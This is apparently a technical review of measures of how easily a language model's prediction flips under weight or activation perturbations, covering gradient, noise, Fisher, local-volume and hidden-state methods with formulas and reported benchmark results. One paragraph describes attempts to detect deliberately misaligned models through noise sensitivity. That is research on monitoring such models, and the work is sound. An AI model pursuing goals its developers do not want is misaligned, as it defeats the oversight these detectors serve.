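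Wei and Ma wanted to explain why trained networks perform well on new data. They prove that, among networks that label all their training examples correctly, the upper bound on the error rate for new examples is lower when the all-layer margins are larger relative to the complexity of the layers. They also trained image classifiers to increase the margin, which improved accuracy. Their theorem concerns the margins across a whole training set, so we can't use it to determine whether an individual prediction with a large margin is more likely to be right.

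### Transformers and the cost of the calculation

The first-order estimate needs only a gradient, which most parts of a transformer have. Mixture-of-experts models are an exception. They send each token to a few of many sub-networks, so a tiny weight change can switch a token to a different sub-network and make the logits jump. The gradient does not capture these jumps.

The exact single-layer formula doesn't apply directly here. The small model described at the start computes 50,257 logits from a hidden state of 768 numbers, so its earlier layers can move the logits in at most 768 independent directions. Changing those layers therefore can't produce most combinations of logits, and the later layers can't be invertible in the required sense. Requiring only that a particular margin reach zero avoids this problem, but the equations are then generally nonlinear again.

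Evans and Tanner accept that their assumptions fail for language models and replace the exact inverse with a linear approximation. On the language model Phi-2, this approximation suggested that later layers, such as layer 30 of 32, need smaller changes than earlier ones to alter the prediction. They call the result a "sensitivity analysis tool rather than a formal certificate". The comparison between layers also depends on how the model stores its scaling, for the reason given in the rescaling objection.

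Memory is the main practical obstacle. A 32-bit copy of a model with 8 billion weights takes 32 GB, and so does each gradient. The search also needs the original weights to measure the total change, so it can use nearly 100 GB before storing any activations. Keeping gradients for 20 rivals would add 640 GB, but the search can compute them one at a time and keep only the best so far.

The L2 estimate by itself needs much less memory. A matrix's gradient is a sum $\sum_t b_t a_t^\top$ over positions in the prompt, where $a_t$ is the vector entering the matrix and $b_t$ is the rate at which the margin changes with the matrix's output. Its squared length is

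$$\sum_{s,t} (b_s\cdot b_t)(a_s\cdot a_t) ,$$

which we can calculate without ever storing the full gradient.

The search needs high numerical precision. If a change of size 0.01 is spread evenly over 8 billion weights, each weight moves by about 0.0000001. Near 0.02, neighbouring BF16 values are about 0.0001 apart, so storing the changed weights in BF16 would erase the change. A search in 32-bit arithmetic avoids this, but the distance it finds is for the 32-bit version of the model.

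If the input and output layers have separate matrices, the output-layer distance $m/(\sqrt2\,\|h\|)$ is also an upper bound on the L2 distance when every layer may change. This bound requires no search, so searching through the deeper layers is useful only if it finds a smaller distance.

### Longer answers

When a model always picks the most likely token, its text changes only if the top token changes at some step. Up to the first such step, the text matches the original. The flip distance of the whole text is therefore the smallest flip distance among its tokens, each calculated given the original text before it. A long answer has many tokens that could flip, and the one with the smallest flip distance may only decide between two phrasings with the same meaning.

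Making the model produce a particular other answer is harder. Any opening tokens that the two answers share must still rank first, and so must the new answer's token where they first differ and each of its tokens after that. The promotion distance at the first differing token is therefore a lower bound on the promotion distance of the complete answer.

Some systems instead score complete candidate answers and choose the one with the highest total probability. The relevant margin is then the difference in log-probability between the two sequences,

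$$D = \ln P(A) - \ln P(B) ,$$

and the first-order estimate is $D/\|\nabla D\|$. The shared opening tokens cancel, but every token after the split contributes.

The leading answer can differ between the two margins. In the earlier example of answers starting with A or B, A leads by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.41, at the first token, but the complete answer starting with B leads each answer starting with A by $\ln(0.4/0.3)$, or 0.29. A system comparing complete answers therefore already chooses B's answer, while a model choosing one token at a time needs a weight change before it prints that answer.

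Total log-probability also favours short answers, so some systems divide it by the number of tokens. For example, an answer of two tokens with probability 0.5 each has a total probability of 0.25, and one of four tokens with probability 0.6 each has 0.13. The shorter answer has the higher total log-probability, but the longer one has the higher average per token. The flip distance for a longer answer therefore depends on the rule the system uses to choose its output.

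## Measuring sensitivity with gradients and random weight noise

Rounding and further training rarely move the weights in the exact direction of the smallest change that flips an answer, so they usually affect the answer far less than a targeted change of the same size would. The simplest model of an untargeted change is random noise added to every weight. If the margin is linear in the weights, we can calculate how often this noise flips the answer.

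### How often noise flips an answer

Suppose every weight receives its own independent random change from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. With one rival, the new margin is $m + g\cdot\Delta$, where $g$ is the margin's gradient and $\Delta$ is the noise. A weighted sum of independent Gaussian numbers is also Gaussian, so $g\cdot\Delta$ has mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma\|g\|$. The answer flips when $g\cdot\Delta$ falls below $-m$, which has probability

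$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{m}{\sigma\|g\|}\right) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right).$$

Here $d = m/\|g\|$ is the L2 flip distance, and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a Gaussian random variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below $z$.

| Flip distance divided by σ | Probability of a flip |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 2.3% |
| 3 | 0.13% |
| 5 | 0.00003% |

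The formula does not include the number of weights, so in a large model the noise can be much larger than the flip distance and still rarely flip the prediction. *Who Built This Model?* (2026), a study of how to tell which language model another was trained from, makes altered copies of models by adding noise with $\sigma = 0.0001$ to all the weight matrices, a level chosen to preserve what the models can do. In a model with a billion weights, this noise has an L2 norm of about $\sigma\sqrt{10^9}$, or 3.2. If a prediction has a flip distance of 0.0003, the noise is about ten thousand times as large as the smallest change that would flip it, but it flips the prediction in only about one copy out of 740 (0.13%).

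Only the part of the noise that lies along the gradient affects the margin. The noise is spread over a billion perpendicular directions in this weight space, so its component along any one of them is typically about 0.0001. Flipping the prediction requires a component of 0.0003 along the gradient.

The random-noise model also gives a less pessimistic picture of rounding than the L∞ distance does. *TPV* (Arpit, 2025) models rounding to multiples of $\delta$ as an independent error in each weight, uniformly distributed between $-\delta/2$ and $\delta/2$, with standard deviation $\delta/\sqrt{12}$. If many weights contribute to the margin, the combined effect of their errors is close to Gaussian and the flip formula still works. A rounding step of 0.00035 then corresponds to $\sigma = 0.0001$, which gives a flip probability of 0.13% in the example. If the margin depends equally on all billion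 weights, the L∞ distance guarantees the same answer only for steps below about 0.00000002, roughly 18,000 times finer.

Rounding a particular model is deterministic, because each weight has one nearest value. The 0.13% is therefore better read as the share of predictions we should expect to flip, among many with the same flip distance.

A researcher can also use noise to estimate a flip distance without computing a gradient. They make many copies of the model, add different random noise to each copy's weights, run each copy on the prompt and record the margin. If the margins have standard deviation $s$, then $s \approx \sigma\|g\|$ and the flip distance is about $\sigma m/s$. For example, a margin of 1.2 that varies by 0.4 gives a flip distance of $3\sigma$. A hundred copies are enough to estimate $s$ to within about 7%, whereas counting flips would take thousands because so few copies flip.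 The researcher can reuse the same noisy copies for every prompt but would have to compute a new gradient for each one.

### Curved margins and several rivals

The formula assumes the margin stays linear over the full length of the noise. In the example the noise has length 3.2, so a linear approximation that is accurate out to the flip distance of 0.0003 may be inaccurate over the noise.

If the margin's second derivative with respect to each weight averages $h$ over $N$ weights, noise shifts the average margin by $\frac12\sigma^2Nh$. With a billion weights and $\sigma = 0.0001$, this is $5h$. An average second derivative of −0.1 would therefore lower the average margin by about 0.5, and a prediction whose original margin was smaller than that would flip in most noisy copies. The linear formula cannot produce this result, because it never gives a flip probability above one half. Repeating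 the experiment with $\sigma$ doubled tests whether the margin is close to linear. If it is, the average margin stays the same and its standard deviation doubles.

Having several close rivals also raises the flip probability, because any of them might overtake the top answer. Suppose only the output layer receives noise. One prediction has a single close rival at a distance of $3\sigma$, and another has six rivals at $3.1\sigma$ each. The second has the larger flip distance, but noise flips it about 0.5% of the time, compared with 0.13% for the first. Ranking prompts by flip probability can therefore give a different order from ranking them by flip distance, even when every margin is linear.

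If some weights receive more noise than others, or if their changes are correlated, the variance of the margin is $g^\top C g$ instead of $\sigma^2\|g\|^2$. The covariance matrix $C$ describes how much each weight varies and how each pair of weights varies together. The flip probability becomes $\Phi(-m/\sqrt{g^\top C g})$.

### The gradient norm as a measure of uncertainty

Many settings of a model's weights could fit its training data about equally well. If those settings give different answers to a question, the data did not determine the answer. Statisticians call this epistemic uncertainty, and they distinguish it from aleatoric uncertainty, which remains no matter how much data there is, for example because a question has several good answers.

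Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, estimate epistemic uncertainty from a single gradient. They start with a first-order expansion of the answer's probability $p$ around the trained weights $\theta^*$:

$$p(\theta) \approx p(\theta^*) + q\cdot(\theta-\theta^*),$$

where $q$ is the gradient of the probability, not of the margin. The variance of $p$ across plausible weight settings is then $q^\top C q$. For a language model with billions of weights, $C$ has more than $10^{18}$ entries, and estimating it properly requires the training data, which developers seldom release. Grünefeld and colleagues assume that every weight is equally uncertain and that the uncertainties are independent. The variance then becomes $\sigma^2\|q\|^2$, and because $\sigma$ is the same for every prompt, $\|q\|^2$ alone is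 enough to rank them. For aleatoric uncertainty they use $p(1-p)$.

The assumption of equal uncertainty is certainly false in detail, so they compared it with estimating $C$ from whatever text is available. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to sort newsgroup posts into 20 categories, then estimated the covariance for its final classifying layer from posts on one group of topics at a time. Each estimate made the model look too certain about the topics used to produce it. The rank correlation with a reference that used posts from all the groups was 0.979 for the equal-uncertainty assumption and 0.920 to 0.962 for the single-topic estimates. A representative sample of posts did slightly better, at 0.984, but someone without the training data can't know whether a sample is representative.

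Grünefeld and colleagues tested the gradient score on small artificial classification problems, where they could sample plausible weight settings directly. The rank correlation between the score and the sampled variance ranged from 0.44 to 0.99. As network size increased, the correlation fell from 0.97 at 12 weights to 0.66 at about 17,000, then rose to 0.87 at about a million. A further comparison, using a reference method that needs less compute, included networks of up to about 67 million weights, so the evidence doesn't cover the much larger language models they tested later.

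The models were Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.2 3B, OLMo 1B and Phi-4. The researchers tested whether the scores distinguished right answers from wrong ones on two question sets. TriviaQA tests factual recall, such as the title of Michael Jackson's autobiography. TruthfulQA targets common misconceptions, such as what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. For answers with several tokens, the researchers averaged the token probabilities and took the gradient of the average.

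The table gives the AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing gives 0.50. Semantic entropy measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning, naive entropy measures how much they differ in wording, and P(True) is the probability the model gives, when asked, that its own answer is true.

| Method | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
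|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Naive entropy | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| $p(1-p)$ | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Gradient norm | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Gradient norm and $p(1-p)$ | 0.61 | 0.63 |

The gradient norm alone performs about as well as guessing on TriviaQA and only slightly better on TruthfulQA. Most of the combined method's performance comes from $p(1-p)$, which needs no gradient. Adding the gradient norm raised the TruthfulQA score by 0.027, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.002 to 0.054, and made no significant difference on TriviaQA. These are averages across models, and individual models differ widely. For Phi-4, the gradient norm alone scored 0.63 on TruthfulQA but 0.42 on TriviaQA, which is worse than guessing. The method's clearest advantage is speed, as it ran 46 to 107 times faster than the three methods that need extra sampled answers.

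These results also suggest how well injecting noise into the weights would detect false answers. If the noise is small and has the same variance $\sigma^2$ for every weight, the variance of an answer's probability across noisy copies is approximately $\sigma^2\|q\|^2$. A detector based on that variance would rank answers in nearly the same order as the gradient norm, so it should perform about as well.

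In a further test, a classifier was trained on the gradient norms from three models and applied to the fourth. The mean AUROC was 0.48 on TruthfulQA and 0.44 on TriviaQA. Whether high gradient norms go with right or wrong answers must differ between models, because that direction is all a classifier with a single score learns. The different scales of the models' weights don't explain the result, since rescaling the score does not change the AUROC. On TruthfulQA, for example, Phi-4's AUROC was 0.63 with a classifier trained on Phi-4 and 0.37 with one trained on the other models, which is the value that reversing the direction would give.

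### A gradient norm without the margin

The first-order flip distance divides the margin by the length of its gradient, whereas Grünefeld and colleagues use only a gradient, and of a different quantity. With two possible answers, the two gradients are related by

$$q = p(1-p)\,g .$$

If a model gives the answers to two prompts the same probability, the prompt with the larger $\|q\|$ has the smaller flip distance. In the two-weight model, the answers to prompts (1, 0) and (3, 4) both have probability 0.73. Their probability gradients have lengths 0.20 and 0.98, and their flip distances are 1 and 0.2, so both measures differ by a factor of five.

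When the probabilities differ, the two measures can disagree.

| Margin | Length of the margin's gradient | Flip distance | Probability | Length of the probability's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 60 | 0.10 | 0.998 | 0.15 |

The second prediction has by far the largest gradient norm, but it also needs the largest weight change to flip, because its probability has a long way to fall even though it changes quickly. The first and third predictions have equal flip distances, but the third has a smaller gradient norm because the softmax function flattens out near 1. A prediction with a large margin can therefore have a small gradient norm even when its logit changes quickly.

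With two answers, $p$ and $\|q\|$ together determine the first-order flip distance:

$$d = \frac{p(1-p)\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}{\|q\|} .$$

The combined method in the question-answering tests therefore had closely related information. However, its classifier used a weighted sum of the two scores instead of this ratio, and the answers were free text, with many possible alternatives to each token.

### Test prediction variance

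Arpit measures how far a model's outputs move when a given kind of noise disturbs its weights. His test prediction variance (TPV) is the average squared movement over inputs $x$ and weight changes $\Delta$:

$$\text{TPV} = \mathbb{E}\,\|f(x;\theta+\Delta)-f(x;\theta)\|^2 \approx \mathrm{Tr}(HC) .$$

Here $f$ is the model's list of outputs, $C$ is the covariance of the noise, and $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. $H$ is the average of $J^\top J$ over inputs, where each row of $J$ is the gradient of one output. With equal noise on every weight, TPV is $\sigma^2$ times the squared length of each output's gradient, summed over outputs and averaged over inputs.

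The formula represents the model by $H$ and the noise by $C$, so rounding can be compared with other noise, such as the random fluctuations of training, by changing only $C$. For a single prompt with the margin as the only output, TPV equals the variance in the flip-probability formula.

TPV does not account for the margin, though, which limits it as a measure of robustness. Halving all the logits with a fixed multiplier cuts TPV to a quarter but leaves every flip distance unchanged. TPV also counts changes that shift all the logits equally, which cannot change a prediction. Because it averages over inputs, it describes the whole model and can hide a few fragile predictions among many robust ones.

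Arpit tested TPV mainly on image classifiers and on small networks trained on artificial data, with additional tests on BERT, an early language model. TPV varied by more than five orders of magnitude across 324 combinations of artificial data, network and noise. Its value on the training data still nearly matched its value on new data, even when a network's predictions were much worse on the new data. The two did not match closely when there were only 10 training examples. When they do match, a developer can estimate TPV on new data from training inputs without labels.

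A model can have low TPV and still perform poorly. Arpit trained image classifiers with increasingly strong regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. TPV and the loss on new images fell together at first, but once the regularisation was strong enough to make the networks underfit, the loss rose while TPV kept falling.

In another experiment, Arpit trained the same network with seven settings of weight decay, a penalty on large weights, then measured how much each version's outputs changed when he trained it further on noisy labels. Sensitivity to equal noise in the weights did not identify the versions that changed most, but a form of TPV that used the weight changes from training on noisy labels did. Training moves weights in particular directions, so a model can tolerate equal noise well and its outputs can still change a lot with further training.

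### A measure based on Fisher information

Gradient lengths depend on how a model stores its weights, which is the rescaling problem again. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Breach in the Shield*, avoid this by measuring each weight change through its effect on the output probabilities. Their score is the largest possible squared change in $f = -\ln p$, where $p$ is the top answer's probability, relative to the squared movement of the whole probability distribution. For small changes it equals

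$$F = \nabla f^\top G^{-1}\,\nabla f, \qquad G = \sum_y p_y\,(\nabla \ln p_y)(\nabla \ln p_y)^\top .$$

The matrix $G$ is the Fisher information, which describes how quickly the output distribution changes in each direction of weight space. $G$ usually has no inverse because some directions leave the outputs unchanged. Dai and colleagues therefore do the calculation only in the directions that do change them. Rescaling the weights in a way that preserves the outputs does not change the score.

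This invariance has a cost. With two possible answers, $\nabla f = -(1-p)\,g$ and $G = p(1-p)\,g g^\top$. The margin's gradient $g$ cancels, leaving

$$F = \frac{1-p}{p} .$$

The prompts (1, 0) and (3, 4) therefore both score 0.37, although one prediction flips after a fifth of the weight change that the other needs. With more than two possible answers, the maximum score is $(1-p)/p$, and a model reaches it whenever its weights can move all the probabilities independently. Applied to a whole model, the score then contains no more information than the probability.

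The score can still distinguish between individual weights. Suppose three answers have probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. A weight that affects only the top answer's logit scores 1, while a weight that raises one rival's logit and lowers the other's by the same amount scores 0. Neither score depends on how strongly the weight affects the logits.

Dai and colleagues tested models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights. In one test, they gave the language model Qwen2 geography questions with four answer choices. Accuracy stayed about the same when they set a random 5% of the weights to zero, but fell below 25%, the rate expected from guessing, when they zeroed the 1% with the highest scores. The highest-scoring weights were evidently important, but comparing them with random ones cannot show whether the score identifies important weights better than a plain gradient would. Setting a weight to zero also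 changes it by 100%, far more than the small changes that the formula describes.

The scores Dai and colleagues report may not follow the printed definition exactly. In an example with an image, the model gave its answer a probability of 0.72 and the only serious alternative 0.28, which limits the score to 0.39. But they report scores of up to 4.9 for parts of the image. They may have rescaled the scores or added them up over several pixels.

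### Local volume

A gradient describes only what happens close to the current weights. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) instead move the weights in random directions until the model's behaviour changes. The further they can move the weights, the larger the surrounding region of weight space where the model behaves nearly the same. They call the size of this region the local volume.

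They measure behaviour by the KL divergence, which expresses in units called nats how far one set of probabilities is from another. For each random direction $u$, they search for the distance $r(u)$ at which the average divergence from the original model reaches a threshold, usually 0.01 nats. In a model with $n$ weights, the volume is

$$V = V_n\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[r(u)^n\right],$$

where $V_n$ is the volume of an $n$-dimensional ball of radius 1.

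The power of $n$ makes this average extremely hard to estimate. The language model, Pythia 31M, has about 31 million weights, so a direction with a distance 1% longer than another contributes about $10^{134{,}000}$ times as much to the average. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the longest distance in the sample.

Random sampling is also unlikely to find the longest directions. Suppose the region is an ellipsoid with half its axes of length 10 and half of length 1. A random direction has components along all the axes, and the short axes limit how far it extends, so nearly every sample gives a distance of about 1.4. A ball with the same volume as the ellipsoid would have radius 3.2. With 31 million weights, this difference makes the estimated volume too small by about 11 million orders of magnitude.

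Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by sampling flat directions more often, using information the training algorithm has already collected about how steeply the loss changes with each weight. They then correct the average for the uneven sampling. An estimate of this kind is very unlikely to be much too large, so a method that gives a larger volume is almost certainly more accurate. They also weight each part of the region by the probability that a newly initialised network would land there, because some weights can change without affecting predictions on the test inputs, which makes the plain volume infinite. For Pythia 31M, they estimated the probability of landing in the region at about 1 in 10^360,000,000. They say it is unclear how close this is to the true value.

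The local volume can be a poor guide to the flip distance even when the estimate is accurate. Take the earlier example with a billion weights and a flip distance of 0.0003. If the margin stays linear, half of all random directions raise it and never flip the answer. In the other half, the typical distance to a flip is about 14, roughly 47,000 times the flip distance. The divergence threshold also does not correspond to a flip. With two possible answers, the prediction flips when the top answer falls from 51% to 49%, but the divergence is only 0.0008 nats. If the top answer falls from 99% to 95%, the divergence is 0.025 nats and the prediction stays the same.

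The research group EleutherAI, where Scherlis and Belrose developed the method, later tried it on two practical tasks. One was to identify models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned, meaning to pursue goals their developers would not want. Adding random noise to the activations distinguished these models from aligned ones. When the noise was added to the weights instead, the misaligned models' outputs changed slightly less on average than the aligned models' did, but the difference was too small for reliable detection.

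The other task was to detect anomalous inputs, which a model processes differently from a trusted set. EleutherAI computed a local volume for each input and flagged the inputs with the smallest volumes. This gave an average AUROC of 0.38 over eight datasets, so a small volume was, if anything, a sign of a normal input. A second version listed each input's distances along a fixed set of random directions, so that no single long direction could dominate, and flagged inputs with unusual lists. It averaged 0.57 over ten datasets, while methods that used the model's activations directly reached 0.74 to 0.76. Neither version used the margin or the most damaging direction, so these poor results are stronger evidence against random weight noise as a detector than against the flip distance.

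## Perturbing activations instead of weights

To measure how easily a language model's answer changes, researchers often perturb its activations instead of its weights. Llama-3.1-8B has about 8 billion weights, but its last hidden state has only 4,096 numbers. After changing that state, they only have to rerun the output layer, and they don't have to store a second copy of the model.

### The smallest change to the last hidden state

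Let $h$ be the last hidden state, and let $w_a$ and $w_r$ be the output rows of the top answer and a rival. Adding $\delta$ to $h$ changes the margin $m$ between them by $(w_a-w_r)\cdot\delta$. By the same Cauchy–Schwarz argument as before, the shortest change that brings the rival level points directly against $w_a-w_r$ and has length

$$\frac{m}{\|w_a-w_r\|} .$$

This formula is exact because the logits are linear in $h$. The hidden-state flip distance is its smallest value over all rivals. The output-layer weight distance divides the same margin by $\sqrt2\,\|h\|$, which depends on the length of the hidden state and not on the output rows.

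The two distances can disagree about which rival is closest. In the Australian example, $h$ is (2, 1) and Canberra is the top answer.

| Rival | Margin | Distance between output rows | Smallest hidden-state change | Smallest output-weight change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 1.0 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.32 |
| Melbourne | 2.5 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0.79 |

Subtracting (0.5, 1.5) from the hidden state gives Canberra and Melbourne logits of 1.0 each and leaves Sydney at 0.25. Melbourne is the least probable of the three answers, but it needs a smaller change to the hidden state than Sydney does to tie with Canberra, because Sydney's row is much more similar to Canberra's.

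For some tokens, no change to $h$ can make them the top prediction. If a token's row in the output weights is the average of two other tokens' rows, its logit is always the average of their logits, so it cannot exceed both. Changing the output weights can always make such a token the top prediction, as long as $h$ isn't zero.

The shortest change may also lead to a hidden state that the model could never produce. If a final normalisation layer gives every hidden state the same length, the state (1.5, −0.5) is too short. Stretching it to the original length multiplies all the logits by the same factor, so the tie remains, but the change grows from 1.58 to 1.71.

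### The Token Constraint Bound

The Token Constraint Bound measures how far the last hidden state can move before the output probabilities change by more than a chosen amount. *How Stable is the Next Token?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, ICLR 2026) proposed it, and *Beyond Confidence*, the same paper under another title, gives the full derivation.

For a small $\delta$, the list of probabilities $p$ changes by approximately $J\delta$, where the matrix $J$ contains the rate at which each probability changes with each number in $h$. The L2 norm of this change is at most $\|J\|_F\|\delta\|$, where $\|J\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $J$. Keeping the change below a tolerance $\varepsilon$ gives the bound:

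$$\text{TCB} = \frac{\varepsilon}{\|J\|_F}, \qquad \|J\|_F^2 = \sum_i p_i^2\,\|w_i-\mu\|^2, \qquad \mu = \sum_j p_jw_j .$$

The vector $\mu$ is the probability-weighted average of the output rows. The bound is large when one token has nearly all the probability, because $\mu$ is then close to that token's row and the other terms are tiny. It is also larger when the likely tokens have similar rows.

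Liu and colleagues describe the bound as the disturbance a model can withstand before its "dominant next-token prediction significantly changes". But the formula limits movement of the whole distribution, which is not the same as a change of top output. With only two possible answers,

$$\text{TCB} = \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt2\,p(1-p)\,\|w_a-w_r\|}, \qquad \text{flip distance} = \frac{\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}{\|w_a-w_r\|} .$$

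When the two answers tie, the flip distance is zero but the bound is $2.83\,\varepsilon/\|w_a-w_r\|$. The mismatch grows with the number of tied answers. If $n$ tokens are equally likely and their rows all lie at distance $s$ from their average, the bound is $\varepsilon\sqrt n/s$. The bound for a thousand-way tie is therefore about 22 times the bound for a two-way tie with the same $s$, although an arbitrarily small perturbation can change the top output in both cases.

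The experiments use a tolerance of $\varepsilon = 1$. The distribution has to move by only $(p_1-p_2)/\sqrt2$, at most 0.71, for a rival with probability $p_2$ to draw level with a top answer at $p_1$. A tolerance of 1 therefore allows any prediction to flip, and the linear approximation is unreliable for changes that large. Liu and colleagues reply that they only compare scores, and $\varepsilon$ indeed doesn't affect a ranking. But for the scores to rank prompts by how close they are to flipping, the tolerance would have to vary with $p_1-p_2$.

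The mismatch appears in the paper's measurements on Llama-3.1-8B. Across 309 varied prompts, the bound had a correlation of 0.95 with the effective vocabulary size, $1/\sum_i p_i^2$, which is larger when the model spreads its probability over more tokens. Its correlation with the margin between the top two tokens was −0.40, so predictions with wider margins tended to have smaller bounds. Across 360 prompts designed to produce confident predictions, the bound's correlation was 0.62 with the margin and 0.08 with the effective vocabulary size. The bound is therefore a rough guide to the flip distance among confident predictions, but it is misleading across a mixed set.

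Liu and colleagues also used the bound to improve prompts. On multiple-choice questions that the model answered unreliably, they revised the prompts to raise both accuracy and the bound. Accuracy rose from 40% to 70%, and worst-case accuracy under small changes to the prompt rose from 15% to 30%. In a separate comparison, prompts chosen with the bound had a worst-case accuracy of 65%, against 40% for prompts chosen to maximize the probability of the right answer. Average accuracy was similar, at 72% and 70% respectively.

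These results call for some caution because the revisions targeted accuracy as well as the bound, and because some figures for the unreliable questions are inconsistent. An average margin of 1.5 implies an average effective vocabulary size of at least 1.4, but *Beyond Confidence* reports 1.01.

A wrong answer can have a higher bound than a right one. On one arithmetic problem, the model answered the original prompt correctly, with a bound of 8.2. Adding the clarification "7 days" to the question made the answer wrong and raised the bound to 47. The answer was also wrong when the prompt included an instruction to use algebra and had no worked examples, and the bound was about 49,450. The margin also rose, from 3.25 to 5.23 and then 11.29.

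### Flip distance as one feature among many

*Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called CCPS. The method takes the last hidden state used to predict each token of an answer and moves it in the direction that lowers the token's probability fastest. It tests distances of 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20, and records how far the state moves before another token becomes the most likely.

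The perturbation moves the hidden state along $\mu-w_a$, the direction from the answer's row to the average row. This direction is not chosen for any particular rival, so it may not be the shortest route to a tie. In the Australian example, moving this way produces a tie at a distance of 2.16, compared with 1.58 for the shortest change. The recorded distance is therefore an upper bound on the hidden-state flip distance, and a coarse one because the steps are 4 units apart.

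This distance is one of 75 features that Khanmohammadi and colleagues compute for each token. The others include the token's original probability, the original margin, and how the probabilities change at each step. A small neural network, trained on answers labelled right or wrong, uses the features to estimate the probability that an answer is right.

The tests of CCPS covered four models with 8 to 32 billion weights, on multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the MMLU exam questions and on a harder set called MMLU-Pro. On average, the gap between estimated confidence and actual accuracy was about 55% smaller than with the strongest earlier method, and the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers was 6 percentage points higher. The gains varied a lot between models and question formats. On multiple-choice MMLU, CCPS raised the AUROC for Qwen2.5-14B from 0.65 to 0.82 but only equalled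 an earlier method for Llama-3.1-8B, at 0.77. On the open-ended questions, an earlier method had a higher AUROC for two of the four models.

All these gains come from the 75 features together. In an analysis of how each feature affects the network's estimates, a larger flip distance consistently raised the estimated confidence, but the original entropy and the margins after disturbance also influenced it. The network therefore uses the flip distance, but the analysis doesn't show how well the flip distance would predict correctness alone, or whether it adds anything to the original margin.

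### Disturbing earlier layers

Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness*, search for the smallest change to a model's activations that changes the meaning of its answer. They use the Jacobian lens, which finds a direction in each layer's activations that makes a given token more likely to appear later, on average over many prompts. Just before the model answers, they use the lens to find the token that the model's last ten layers most often favour. They then push the activations in all ten layers towards or away from that token.

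The size of the perturbation is a fraction $\alpha$ of each activation's length. Komanduri and colleagues raise $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 0.50 in steps of 0.01 and stop when the answer changes. They call the value of $\alpha$ at that point the causal robustness margin. Because they search along only one line, a smaller perturbation in another direction might also change the answer.

They tested three models with 7 to 12 billion weights on five sets of questions. Right answers had a larger average margin than wrong ones in all 15 combinations of model and question set. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, the average was 0.151 for right answers and 0.047 for wrong ones. As a detector of wrong answers, the margin had an AUROC between 0.56 and 0.75, but it did better than the probability of the top token in only four combinations.

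The margin was more useful when combined with other measures. Adding it to self-consistency, the agreement among ten sampled answers, raised the AUROC in all 15 cases. Adding it to the top token's probability raised the AUROC in 11 cases and lowered it in four, including all three models on medical exam questions.

Komanduri and colleagues also trained the models on facts about some of the people and things in a question set, then measured the margins again. Llama's accuracy on these subjects rose from 11% to 55%, and its average margin rose from 0.042 to 0.060. Its margin fell slightly on subjects left out of the training. But Qwen2.5-7B's margin rose by 0.018 on the trained subjects and by 0.016 on the others, so learning the facts explains little of Qwen's increase. Gemma-3-12B's average margin on the trained subjects was only 0.012 before training. Since the smallest push was 0.01, most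 of its answers must have changed at the first step, and the test could not rank them.

*Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds noise before the first layer, to the input embeddings of the question and the written response. The random version does this 20 times and measures how much each response token's log-probability varies. The adversarial version changes every number in the embeddings by 0.0001, in the direction that lowers the probability of the whole response, and scores each token by how far its log-probability falls.

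Neither score measures flip distance. In one example, a model tracking football positions wrongly wrote that a player was now "left" midfielder. Random noise lowered the probability of "left" from 0.773 to 0.696 and raised that of "right" from 0.222 to 0.295. The difference in log probability fell from 1.25 to 0.86, so "left" was sensitive to the noise but remained the top prediction.

The scores still helped find mistakes. Wen and colleagues collected 300 flawed responses to maths problems and 300 to logic problems from each of three models with 7 to 8 billion weights. GPT-5.6 marked the first wrong sentence in each response, and people who checked 180 of these labels agreed with 94% of them. The 10% of sentences with the highest adversarial scores included the first wrong one in 34% to 45% of responses, while the 10% with the least probable tokens included it in 15% to 27%. The adversarial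 scores took 0.28 seconds to compute for a response that took the model about 13 seconds to write.

Factual errors were harder to find. In short biographies written by the same models, a method that compares many sampled responses detected false claims with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.89. Every other method, including both embedding scores, stayed below 0.72. Wen and colleagues suggest that invented facts depend less on the preceding text, so disturbing that text may not reveal them.

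### Removing attention heads

A transformer's attention heads carry information between positions in the text. Kim, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models*, test how much an answer depends on particular heads. They choose a layer about 60% of the way through the model and switch off each of its 32 heads with probability 0.15. They repeat this 40 times, and their score is the average KL divergence of the 40 predictions from their mean. The main version of the score discounts disagreement between similar words, such as "sleep" and "sleeping".

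Kim and colleagues predicted that the score would work when the answer is in a supplied passage, because heads have to carry it from there, and would fail when the model answers from memory. They tested four models with 4 to 8 billion weights on three sets of passage questions and on TriviaQA without passages. On the passage questions, the best version of the score matched or beat the strongest of 17 other methods in eight of the 12 combinations of model and question set, though only three of its leads were statistically significant. It was significantly worse in the other four. On TriviaQA it did no better than the probability of the whole answer, which needs no extra computation.

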